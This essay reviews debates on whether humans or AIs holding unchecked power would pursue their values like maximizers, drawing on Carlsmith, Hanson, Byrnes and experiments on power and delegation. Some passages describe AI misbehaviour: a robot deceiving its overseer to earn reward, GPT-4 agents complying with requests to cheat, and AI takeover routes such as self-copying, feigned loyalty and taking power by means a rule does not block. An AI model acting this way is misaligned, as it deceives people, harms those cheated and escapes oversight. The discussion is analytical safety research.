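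The slide into trusting only oneself therefore gives a reason to doubt the most extreme form of value fragility, and a better reason to fear anyone having sole power. But not all rulers would be equally dangerous. Almost any agent that optimized the universe without limit may leave it short of perfect, but some would leave it much worse than others would.

### Would future humans be alien too?

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks people who fear AI are too willing to "other" AIs, meaning to treat them as outsiders. He attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

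As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson disputes both claims. He expects AIs to resemble humans, because companies will design them to do jobs that humans do now, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain us. He also thinks we underestimate how much future humans will differ from us. Human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, chance and new technology rather than careful reflection, and he expects that even without AI, the values of people many generations from now would seem alien to us.

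Hanson argues that anyone who considers AIs far less trustworthy than humans is assuming that our human descendants, even if culture changes much faster, would be far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them, and he asks how sure people are of that. We have some reason for confidence, because although values have often changed greatly between generations, children have rarely set out to kill their parents' whole generation.

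Carlsmith finds the first half of Hanson's argument weak. An AI trained to do human jobs need not have human values, just as an employee may do good work without sharing the employer's goals. And laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the power, including the power to enforce those laws. One reader replies that Carlsmith overlooks Hanson's point that AIs may not unite against humans. Clever people could in principle join forces against everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group and have little in common to fight for. This is a good objection to scenarios in which all AIs act together, but it is less helpful if the AIs are divided and none of them cares about humans.

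Carlsmith takes the other half more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how different future humans would be. If human values did drift until our descendants were like paperclip maximizers to us, misaligned AI would be just as bad. We would also have a second problem, and a reason to want more influence over our descendants' values as well.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. If we accidentally created a civilization that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered. We should ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't made us more like them. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have persuaded him that it was wrong. If so,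 preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't give that answer, because he denies that reflection explains much of how values change. If the Greeks would still have been horrified by us after understanding everything, following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us in the same way, and it is hard to see why we should want that.

Even so, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclip maximizer. You divert it towards another button, which will create Bill, who believes in following moral rules. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed, but you have decided what kind of person will exist, and someone could reasonably ask what gave you the right to decide that.

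C. S. Lewis raised a similar worry in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific power for a few hundred people, whom he called the conditioners, to choose the values of everyone born after it. He thought that teachers who believe in an objective morality pass on something that binds them too, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. Conditioners without that belief would be more like poultry-keepers, raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He concluded that they would be tyrants, whatever values they chose.

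Carlsmith rejects parts of Lewis's argument, but he thinks advanced AI could put people alive today in a position like the conditioners'. Even a worldwide democratic vote would involve very few people compared with all those who might live later. People could at least try to influence their descendants' values less, but they can't leave an AI's values to nature, because every way of building one shapes them. A company that trained an AI carelessly for quick profits would still be choosing its values, without knowing what they were.

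## Do people pursue their goals single-mindedly, and would AI make them do so?

The argument that other people's values would ruin the future assumes that whoever controls the future will push those values to the limit. Most people don't pursue their values that way even in their own lives. They watch television, keep promises that cost them money and lose interest in ambitions they once cared about. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, asks what about human brains makes this possible. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about neuroscience, expects powerful future AIs to be ruthless planners, which choose whatever actions best achieve the future they want and treat people as tools or obstacles. He thinks anyone who expects this should be able to explain why humans are mostly different.

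Byrnes briefly rejects three existing explanations for why humans are not ruthless, calling them wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying. Some people say that humans are not clever or reflective enough. Others say that evolution built the mind from separate modules with their own jobs, so no single goal controls behavior. According to shard theory, learning produces many small drives that are triggered by particular situations. The explanation about cleverness matters most here because, if it were right, a person with a superhuman adviser might become ruthless.

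### A reward for being admired

Byrnes's own answer starts from the idea that the brain, like an AI in reinforcement learning, learns to repeat whatever brings reward. He thinks the brain has dozens of built-in rewards and penalties, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. He proposes that one of them, which he calls Approval Reward, accounts for much of human morality.

Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems pleased, your brain gives you a small reward, and if she seems unhappy, you get a small penalty. You learn to want her to like you and what you do. The effect then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. You start to take pride in following rules she would respect, even when you are alone, and to disapprove of people who break them. Byrnes thinks this probably happens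 thousands of times a day.

Rewarding a machine for good behaviour would not usually have this effect. Byrnes predicts that if you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed your robot following the rules, it would learn to want you to notice it following them, and would deceive you when that worked better. Your button presses would depend only on what you saw the robot do. A person's reward comes from the same brain that does the planning, so it can depend on thoughts as well as actions, including a mean plan the person hides from friends.

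Approval also affects which desires people want to have. A paperclip maximizer would keep its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Byrnes thinks people mostly judge a desire by whether their friends and heroes would admire someone who had it. So a person can crave sweets and wish they didn't, or hate homework and wish they liked it. If the people you admire think well of those who change their minds, you will have no strong urge to keep your present goals forever.

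Byrnes argues that even long-term plans depend on approval. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in 15 years has never been rewarded for being a doctor. He thinks she keeps going mostly because of the pride she feels now. He notes that people grow suspicious of plans that seem to offer no such pride. For example, when they hear that someone has taken a highly paid job to give the money away, they tend to assume that the person really wants the money.

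If Byrnes is right, people want different things than a maximizer does, and making them more intelligent would not by itself change that. But he says the wish for approval also leads people to compete for status, claim credit and avoid blame. It can fail to restrain them if they aren't paying attention to someone, misread that person's feelings, or see the person as an enemy, a machine or someone unimportant. Someone who ruled billions of people could pay attention to very few of them. Byrnes also points out that most people in history accepted slavery and massacres while knowing that the victims could think.

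All of this is a hypothesis, including Byrnes's claim that these social drives come from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He says that nobody has worked out all the details.

### Is approval the right explanation?

Readers raised many objections to the post. One reader complained that if approval can explain why someone saves up for a car, it can explain almost anything, and couldn't see what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. This criticism is fair. Pride probably plays some part, but so does looking forward to having the car, and the post offers no way to measure how much each contributes.

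Another reader suggested, more simply, that people don't act like maximizers because they have many appetites and attend to whichever is most pressing. Once they have eaten, they stop thinking about food. When someone does pursue one thing without limit, we usually call it an addiction. Byrnes accepted that features like this could matter too. If they do, people have more than one source of restraint, and someone who cared nothing for approval might still set a goal aside to meet other needs.

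A more hostile reader objected that Byrnes's question assumes intelligent minds are heartless by default and that kindness needs explaining, even though humans, the only known example of human-level general intelligence, are deeply sociable. Byrnes replied that about 1 percent of people are more or less sociopaths, and that everyone else can use a full understanding of other people to outwit or hurt them. So understanding people doesn't guarantee caring about them. This dispute matters more for AIs than for humans, since both sides agree that most humans care about others.

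One commenter argued that people are ruthless seekers of power who seem kind only because open cruelty is a bad strategy, citing the Nazis, who tried it and lost. Byrnes answered that some people die for others, and that families comfort dying relatives even when they have nothing to gain. He added that a ruthless planner would not watch television, as people do.

In a milder version of this view, caring about approval is a sensible policy in an unpredictable world. You tip a waiter you will never see again because being considerate is a good habit, and you can't know whose help you will need. Byrnes replied that intelligent agents learn why a rule works and drop it when it no longer helps. For example, he used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he understands the reason, he sometimes doesn't.

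The two views imply different behavior from a ruler whose machines do everything. If people are considerate only because they might need one another, such a ruler should stop being considerate. If the brain directly rewards imagined approval, the ruler should still show some restraint.

It would still matter whose approval the ruler imagined. One commenter described deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character. They said they began to feel proud of selfish gains, and that the deaths of loved ones have hardly affected them since. This is only one person's account, but something similar could happen to a ruler who heard only from flatterers, or from an AI that praised every decision. Another reader compared the theory to Adam Smith's idea that people judge themselves as an impartial spectator would, and want to deserve praise as well as receive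 it, though a ruler surrounded by flatterers would have poor models for that spectator.

In the same discussion, someone asked a commenter whether people, companies and governments with AI would become more like maximizers. The commenter set this aside as a problem of misuse, separate from how AIs are designed. Byrnes said only that he expects superintelligent AIs to be far scarier than humans, but that powerful humans are scary too.

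### Does restraint survive power?

It is hard to learn what power does to people by watching the powerful, because selfish people may be keener to get power in the first place. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving people power at random. Its first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader divided real money with either one or three followers, who were in the same room and had no say.

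By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders also had a harsher option, which took 180 points in total from their followers and gave the leader 150. Leaders with one follower and no harsher option had an estimated 39 percent chance of taking points. That estimate rose to 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the harsher option, and 78 percent with both.

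In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3 percent said a leader should take the money. The researchers announced this result to everyone. Then 168 of the students served as leaders for 15 rounds. After the fifth round, 72 of them gained two more followers, and for the last five rounds these 72 also got the harsher option.

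Most leaders broke their own standard at least once, even without extra power. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking money, 47 percent of those with less power never took any in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. Students who scored as more honest on a personality test behaved better at the start, but power affected them too.

The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) followed this up by looking at narcissism, without repeating the experiment, and suggested that power may corrupt people by making them feel entitled.

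I would not conclude from these experiments that power changed anyone's character.

 

The leaders may have faced a stronger temptation. With three followers, a leader who gained 50 points took 20 from each follower instead of 60 from one. The harsher option tripled what a leader could gain. Either change might lead someone with the same scruples to take the money more often. This explanation is not very reassuring, though, because control over the world would offer far greater gains and victims whom the ruler would never meet.

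Other research gives little support to the idea that feeling powerful makes people selfish in general. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. The experiments briefly made people feel powerful, then measured how much they helped, gave or cooperated. Overall, feeling powerful had no significant effect.

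Whether anyone was watching did seem to matter. When others could see what they did, people who felt powerful were more generous than people who didn't, by about 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they were less generous by about 0.37 standard deviations, although the margin of error just includes zero. These figures come from only 10 and 13 results, and the published tables contain mistakes, such as estimates that lie outside their own margins of error. If the pattern is real, people who felt powerful behaved rather like the robot that wants you to notice it following the rules, which is awkward for Byrnes's argument.

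In 2012, the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues famously reported that people of high social status behave more selfishly and less ethically than others. In *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, Jung (2023) reports that repeats of two of their field studies, with plans registered in advance, found no such link. Status is different from power, but Bendahan and colleagues had cited Piff's work as a reason to expect power to corrupt.

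Nobody can run an experiment on absolute power. The powerful people in existing experiments are mostly students with a few followers and a little money at stake, and they have to go on living among other people afterwards. The results suggest that many ordinary people will harm others when it pays well enough, and that some won't. Even among the most powerful leaders in the first Swiss experiment, about one in five didn't take the money.

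### Letting a machine do it

AI gives people a new way to act badly, which is to have a machine do it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In the simplest, 597 people each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents as the numbers they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. How many stayed honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

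| How people reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The last figure exaggerates the change somewhat, because the dial had seven settings and anyone who moved it even one notch from the most accurate one counted as a cheat. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people in this group cheated as much as they could.

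Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what the machine should do. Telling a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one is clearly asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. Yet people did not seem to seek out this excuse. In a second experiment with 801 people, those who could choose whether to delegate did so about half the time, whichever kind of instruction they could give.

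In written instructions for the dice game, about a quarter of people asked for some cheating, and they asked it of human helpers about as often as of machines. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, 93 percent of the machines, which ran on the language model GPT-4, complied. Only 42 percent of the human helpers did, even though they would have earned a bonus for following their instructions.

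The researchers found the same gap in a tax game, in which people declared their earnings and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. When asked to cheat fully, 26 percent of humans and 61 percent of machines complied. People also asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9 percent of earnings on average, compared with 85.0 percent for humans.

Refusals matter more when a plan needs several people. Suppose an order takes effect only if three helpers all carry it out, and each independently complies at the rate seen in the dice game. Three humans would all comply about 7 percent of the time (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42), while three machines would do so about 80 percent of the time. Real soldiers and officials also obey out of fear or loyalty, which the helpers in the game had no reason to feel, so real groups of humans could comply much more often.

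AI models can refuse too. The researchers tested four models, all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding a warning usually reduced cheating. The most effective warning explicitly forbade false reports and came at the end of the user's instructions. But a person who wants to cheat won't add such a warning, so someone else would have to build the refusal into the model. A ruler who controlled how the models were trained could leave it out.

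Delegation can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. People who delegated to artificial agents acted more for the common good, possibly because choosing an agent's strategy in advance makes people think about the whole game instead of the next move. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human. The effect of machines on behavior evidently depends on the task and on what people can ask the machine for.

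The dial shows how AI could produce single-minded behaviour without single-minded people. Few participants can have cared about a handful of cents above all else, and most would probably have felt some shame at typing in a false number. The program, which felt no shame, changed the reported rolls until they added up to the total set by the dial. A person with ordinary, half-hearted greed could give a far more capable AI a similar instruction, and the AI might pursue it much harder than the person would.

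### Would a more consistent person become a maximizer?

AI could also change what people want. An AI adviser could point out every conflict among a person's goals and help resolve it. Soares expects artificial minds to sort out their inner conflicts as they grow more capable, and people might do the same with AI's help. The worry is that someone who removed every inconsistency would end up with a single utility function and pursue it as relentlessly as a paperclip maximizer.

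The argument, which Grace questioned, starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a woman would rather live in Rome than Paris, in Paris than London, and in London than Rome. She would pay to move each time and end up where she started, with less money. In a 2025 essay about whether AIs with alien motives could be safe, Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much about real agents from such arguments. He says the losses may be small, and someone who wants to succeed might do better by going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than by making their preferences perfectly consistent.

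He also distinguishes between having consistent preferences at one time and pursuing the same outcome over time. A man might refuse to tell a lie today even though he knows that refusing will lead him to tell five lies next week. He is following a rule about what he does now, not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number he tells himself. His choice today need not involve any contradiction, so an adviser who looked for contradictions would have nothing to correct.

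A person can also be consistent and still want more than one thing. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that wants both X and Y, and values each extra unit of either less than the one before. If it scores outcomes by log X + log Y, and a unit of each takes the same resources, it does best to spend half its resources on each, however much it has. This agent is a maximizer and would always like more resources, but it would never sacrifice all of Y for a little more X. If Y were other people's welfare, the agent would always spend half its resources on it.

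Byrnes expects reflection to change people more than it would change an AI without Approval Reward. People often have desires they are proud of and urges they are not proud of, and reflection helps them act on the desires instead of the urges. With better tools for changing themselves, they might change a great deal, in a direction that would depend on whom they admired. Someone who looked up to patient and generous people might give up a taste for revenge, while someone whose friends admired ruthlessness might get rid of pity. Byrnes remarks that one way to make people more "agentic" (readier to pursue goals by unusual means) is to show them that others will approve.

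*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues, without relying on consistency, that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. It would then always have some use for more matter and energy, even if all its other preferences were satisfied. Humans have many complicated preferences too, and most of us could probably name at least one that we would never finish satisfying.

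Carlsmith replies that a reason to want more power is not by itself enough reason to seize it. He considers four things: how satisfied an agent is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants the power, how strongly it objects to the means of getting it, and how much it fears failing. A single unlimited desire can settle the choice only if taking over has almost no downside for the agent.

Carlsmith is writing about AIs, but the same four considerations apply to a person with AI help. Wealth from AI might make an honest life more satisfying. But loyal machines could make someone more dangerous without making them more ambitious, because they would make failure less likely and less frightening, and could do things the person would find too repulsive to do themselves.

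Much then depends on the person's objections to the means. Carlsmith suggests that moral rules often work as filters. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action. He thinks this makes small differences in people's rules less dangerous than small differences in their ultimate goals. If Bob and Sally have slightly different ideas of honesty, they may disagree about some strange cases, but neither is likely to conclude that honesty calls for taking over the world. Sally would usually be about as safe if Bob followed his idea of honesty as if he followed hers, but a universe optimized for his idea of happiness might be worthless to her.

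Filters can fail, however. A large enough reward may outweigh a rule, as seems to have happened with many of the Swiss students. Or the agent may find a route that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying. He notes that if enough routes are open, the standard argument for AI takeover would apply even to an AI with perfect human scruples, which would take over by means those scruples allow.

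People already find such routes without much help. In the dice experiments, nearly everyone refused to type in a false number, but most people turned the dial at least part of the way towards profit.

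## Do liberal norms make human power different in kind?

People find ways around their scruples, but some of those scruples are about how a strong agent should treat weaker ones who want something else, which is the situation that makes a paperclip maximizer dangerous. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that people differ from the machine both in what they want and in how they treat others with different values. He groups the relevant scruples loosely under niceness, boundaries and liberalism, using "liberalism" for the political tradition of rights and tolerance rather than the American left. If he is right, a neighbour who wants a very different future from yours could still be safe to live beside, even after becoming much stronger than you.

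### Why humane goals are not enough

Even a goal that sounds very humane can give a powerful ruler a reason to replace living people with something more efficient. Carlsmith observed that this is true of strict utilitarianism, which aims to make total happiness as large as possible. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose engineers could build a device that felt as much happiness as a person on only one watt. The power that keeps one person alive would then run a hundred devices, and a ruler who cared only about total happiness would make the exchange without any ill will toward people.

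Replacing happiness with a richer goal would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky isn't a utilitarian, and he hopes for a universe full of what he calls Fun, which is meant to cover much more than pleasure. But the people alive today are very unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement of matter for producing Fun either. Anyone who cares only about what fills the universe has a reason to get rid of them, whether the goal is happiness, Fun or anything else. Yudkowsky doesn't expect kind people to do this, so their kindness must involve more than wanting the universe filled with the right things.

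A utilitarian reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this is a caricature. People like different things, and most also like to be left alone in their own homes. A proper utilitarian sum would count those preferences, so utilitarianism would already include much of liberalism. This fairly describes what many utilitarians want. But if freedom at home is one item in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere would justify taking it away.

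The version of the theory most focused on others is preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences. Carlsmith sees why it appeals to someone who dislikes imposing their will on the world, but he thinks possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists create problems for it. If the preferences of people who don't exist yet count, the best plan may be to create vast numbers of beings who are very easy to please. And if enough sadists want to watch one person suffer, their combined preferences could outweigh that person's.

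Carlsmith's "niceness" is more modest, since it gives only some weight to other agents' wishes. A nice agent would spare any aliens it met, treat them with respect, and help them on their own terms when that took little effort. Carlsmith suggests imagining aliens who discover that they are about to create us, and trying to be creatures they would have no reason to fear in the way Yudkowsky fears paperclip maximizers.

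### Minding other people's business

Even people who give weight to each other's wishes need a way to settle who decides what. People who disagree usually do this by dividing up the world, so that each person decides about their own body and house. A boundary, in this sense, is the limit of what belongs to an agent, such as a body, a home or a country, and others may not cross it without consent or a strong justification.

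Some preferences are about upholding boundaries between people. Most people want thieves to be caught and contracts to be voluntary, whoever is involved. Carlsmith contrasts these with meddling preferences, which concern what someone else does within a space that is properly theirs. His examples of people others might want to change include a woman who listens to noise music, a man who watches trashy television while drunk, and a Mormon. A liberal may wish they spent their time differently and try to persuade them, but doesn't treat that wish as grounds for force.

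Theories that rank whole worlds from better to worse tend to justify interfering in people's private lives, because those lives are part of the world being ranked. A strict utilitarian, for example, might find that the drunk man would get more pleasure from Mozart. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Carlsmith cites, made a related objection to theories of justice that require wealth to follow a fixed pattern. He argued that people who are free to give and trade will soon disturb any pattern, so someone would have to keep interfering to restore it. A paperclip maximizer is an extreme case because it ranks worlds by what every atom is doing, regardless of who owns it.

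Carlsmith thinks only hard power and ethics make boundaries hold. In Yudkowsky's stories, the AI has all the power and no ethics, so it violates every boundary. Humans often respect boundaries for ethical reasons, but they also keep police forces and armies in case some people don't.

### The people who like paperclips

Carlsmith's example of kind and honest paperclip lovers shows the limits of this ethic. At first they are a small sect that appeared in the 1960s, and the richer members own warehouses of paperclips. Liberal norms forbid them to steal wire or cheat their suppliers, and forbid everyone else to raid the warehouses. Nobody has to admire the hobby, but by these standards the sect's values can differ from its neighbours' without creating a problem that anyone needs to solve.

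Then the sect grows rich through fair trade, and its work makes everyone else richer and healthier. Analysts predict that within a few decades it will have more power than all other groups combined, at the same time that new technology lets the dominant group shape the long-run future. Carlsmith asks readers to assume that the sect will keep respecting everyone's rights after that point, a large assumption he makes to find out what would still be wrong.

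The norms still forbid the majority from seizing its neighbours' land or hiding suffering or slavery in its piles of paperclips, and they still forbid the neighbours from attacking it for being successful. They don't clearly forbid making paperclips out of nearly all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that people might reach. Carlsmith calls this outcome a catastrophic waste, though he would oppose it only by the means open to an honest competitor.

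The permitted means differ because self-defence is a special case. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have to, but you may not drive over five people in the road, even if you are dying and can't reach the hospital in time any other way. The paperclip majority resembles the people in the road because it stands between others and something they badly want but isn't attacking them. Carlsmith adds that the more kinds of disagreement a society accepts as grounds for violence, the more it must have either violence or uniformity, and probably violence used to enforce uniformity.

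Liberal societies may not have to stand by while one group becomes dominant. They already restrict how people use land, and they tax the rich. A rule for dividing up distant galaxies before anyone reached them would take no one's property, because nobody owns them yet. Carlsmith asks whether a government could tax rich paperclip lovers to help a crowd of poor staple lovers, and why the political system would let one group become so dominant, but he leaves both questions open. In a democracy, though, the other groups would have to pass such a rule while they still had the votes.

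The paperclip example also makes the outcome look worse than it probably would be under a real human majority. One reader of Carlsmith's essay points out that people can often find value in a passion they don't share, such as a stamp collection or a death metal record. A group that filled the galaxies with its own strange music would leave the rest of us more to enjoy than one that filled them with paperclips.

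Another reader, Wei Dai, gave a reason to keep the galaxies for now rather than share power with AIs that have different values. After a very long time, wiser descendants might work out what is really valuable, and it would be a disaster if they then controlled only a sliver of the universe because their ancestors had given the rest away. Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers could use the same argument against sharing power with the rest of humanity. It seems hard to refute the programmers without also weakening the case against the AIs, unless one appeals to something besides the value of keeping options open, such as the resistance that a power grab would provoke. Dai did cite that resistance, and added that small groups have a poor record of working out morality by themselves.

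### When may outsiders step in?

Liberals don't tolerate everything people do in private. Parents may not torture their children at home, and many people think genocide can justify sending troops into another country. Carlsmith observes that in such cases outsiders usually cross one boundary to stop someone inside it from violating another, whereas a hobby that merely wastes resources doesn't violate anyone's boundaries.

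Yudkowsky tested these intuitions on the podcaster Lex Fridman. He asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by aliens who think so slowly that he could easily outwit them. Fridman and the aliens disagree about what the aliens' world should be like. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice and wouldn't slaughter them all on his way out. But he encouraged Fridman to think about changing their world, and suggested calling this "world optimization" instead of world domination.

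To make the idea attractive, Yudkowsky gave the aliens wars, or something like factory farms. Carlsmith thinks the idea's appeal comes mostly from this detail. If the aliens were peaceful, felt no pain and little pleasure, and spent everything they had on paperclips, he thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman could move to another planet, but he shouldn't overthrow their government and convert their factories to make something more fun, because for a liberal, wanting the world to be different isn't enough to justify that.

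Yudkowsky explored the harder case in *Three Worlds Collide*, a 2009 science fiction story. A human spaceship meets a species whose adults eat nearly all of their children. The children can think and talk, and they scream and run away. The adults love them but consider the killing their highest duty, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They have the technology to have fewer children but have chosen not to use it.

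The ship's pilot wants to come back with an army and rescue the children. A colleague asks what will happen when the children grow up and want to eat their own children. The humans could exterminate the species or guard it forever. They could alter it to have one child at a time, but the adults would then loathe themselves for failing in their duty. The officer responsible for the crew's sanity refuses to allow a crusade until the pilot can say what he would replace the present horror with, which is a good question for anyone who plans to use great power to end an injustice.

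Then a third species arrives, more advanced than the other two. These aliens have abolished their own pain, and they feel about human childhood much as the humans feel about the eating of children. In their view, a human child with a broken finger cries for the pain to stop, and adults who could build a painless world have decided not to. The newcomers propose to change all three species. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. In return, the newcomers would learn to make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour. To please the child-eaters, both humans and newcomers would also start having extra babies and eating most of them before they became conscious. The human captain admits that this offer is more generous than the one his own crew had been planning to make to the child-eaters.

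The same principle therefore justifies two interventions, and most readers probably approve of only one. A liberal can point out that being eaten alive is far worse than breaking a finger, and that most human adults do not wish they had been altered. But somebody has to decide how much harm is enough to justify intervening, and in practice the strongest party decides. Carlsmith accepts that liberalism isn't neutral, and that deciding what counts as abuse requires drawing on particular human values.

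A critic of liberalism, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggests another kind of peace, in which humans would still care about child abuse but only when the children were human. That would prevent the war but leave the alien children to be abused, so tolerance can have victims too.

The exception for grave harm is also worryingly wide. A person who took control of the world tomorrow would find wars, prisons and hungry children, and would always have reasons to overrule other people. Such a ruler would differ from a maximizer in where the interference stopped, because closing a torture chamber doesn't require changing the rest of how people live.

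### Can a rule survive astronomical stakes?

Many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but that it might be right to kill one to save a million. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology. It holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, unless the results are better by a large enough margin. Carlsmith notes in passing that this rule offers less protection than it seems to when the whole future is at stake.

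Suppose that a ruler may kill innocent people only if at least a million good lives are gained for each person killed. If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies could support only as many people as the Earth does now, there would be 20 billion possible lives for every living person, which is 20,000 times the threshold. The rule would therefore permit mass murder by a ruler who believed that killing was the only way to secure those lives and who counted creating a life as equal to saving one.

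One response is to deny that creating lives counts in the same way as saving them. Another is to make the rule absolute, though many people find it hard to believe that no catastrophe could ever justify an exception. A more practical response is that a ruler could follow the rule and lose very little. If there are 20 billion galaxies, leaving our entire galaxy to the people already in it would give up one part in 20 billion of the total, and anyone who gave other people's wishes even a very small weight would do that. So the rule is at risk mainly when the ruler thinks living people could block the project or take it over, because sparing them might then mean losing everything.

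That belief comes easily to people who want power. In one of the two endings of *Three Worlds Collide*, humans destroy one of their own inhabited star systems to keep the pain-abolishing aliens from reaching the rest of humanity. The characters have good evidence that nothing else will work. Real rulers have usually had worse evidence and a stronger personal interest in the conclusion. Carlsmith warns that seeking power can violate the values it was supposed to serve, since many of those values concern who may hold power. Someone who seizes the world to find out whether doing so was right may learn too late that it was wrong.

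### When the strong no longer need the weak

Liberal norms help rivals avoid fighting and let them trade, which is most useful to groups that could seriously harm each other. A cynic might say that groups follow these norms only for these practical benefits, and that tolerance would end as soon as one group could ignore the rest.

Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes lists several ways technology might bring that moment closer. Tiny robots that ignore every boundary may be much easier to build than robots that respect boundaries, or defences against the ones that don't. Someone who wants allies today has to be charming or generous or share the proceeds, whereas an AI might run more copies of itself, perhaps on chips taken from its rivals. And an agent that respects norms only for its reputation can behave as well as a sincere one in public, then take what it wants when nobody can stop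 it, so other things being equal it will end up with more of the future than the sincere one. Byrnes takes no firm position on how decisive any of this will be.

He also thinks people differ from AIs because very few people can act like loyal friends for years and then betray their allies at the best moment. Most people act friendly because they feel friendly, and the minority who don't feel that way tend to be too impulsive to keep up the act for years. This has probably protected human societies from many would-be tyrants. AI could weaken that protection without changing anyone's character, because an AI adviser could help an impatient, callous person stick to a long-term plan.

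Part of Carlsmith's answer to the cynic is that niceness helped the people and societies that practised it, which helps explain why people came to value it for its own sake. A value that began as a useful habit can outlast its usefulness, just as people still love their children after the children have left home. He also expects a period in which humans and AIs have roughly comparable power, when new bargains and institutions could still make any later concentration of power less likely. This second point gives more practical guidance because it doesn't require predicting how a person would behave after centuries of not needing anyone else.

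### Empty worlds with secure property

A future could respect every legal right and still be horrible. If machines did all work more cheaply than people could, people might sell their land to pay for food, have fewer children, and eventually die out. The buyers could be programs that feel nothing, and they would have broken no contracts. Carlsmith mentions a similar future, in which all conscious beings lose their property or die through legal competition, to show that minimal liberalism can't guarantee even a slightly good outcome.

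Richer norms would forbid more. Most liberal countries already refuse to let people starve because they made bad bargains, and few allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But each added norm requires somebody to decide what people are owed, which brings back some of the disagreement that boundaries were supposed to avoid.

The same critic in the comments on Carlsmith's essay doubts that we can rely so heavily on boundaries. A new block of flats takes its neighbours' sunlight, so strict respect for boundaries can stop a city from building homes. Parents cross a child's boundaries when they abuse the child, but also when they insist on school or a vaccination. People tell these cases apart by asking what harms the child, and they argue bitterly about that. The critic also expects that if a powerful AI had the job of protecting boundaries, everyone would learn to describe whatever they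 wanted as protection from a violation.

These are good reasons not to give a machine the concept as its only goal. They are weaker as objections to liberal habits among people, who already settle such cases through courts, elections and some compromise. Another reader defends liberalism modestly, as the best way anyone has found to handle conflicts of value without war. The critic proposes that each side negotiate for as much as it can get. The reader answers that totalizing ideologies, whose followers won't settle for less than everything, are as popular as ever.

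### Does tolerance depend on consciousness?

The paperclip lovers are human, so nobody doubts that they have feelings. People who share the world with AIs will have to decide whether to extend the same tolerance to agents that may have no feelings. Many people think only conscious beings can be wronged. On that view, if the machines aren't conscious, a ruler might fill the world with obedient ones and owe them nothing, or switch off a million uncooperative ones without wronging any of them.

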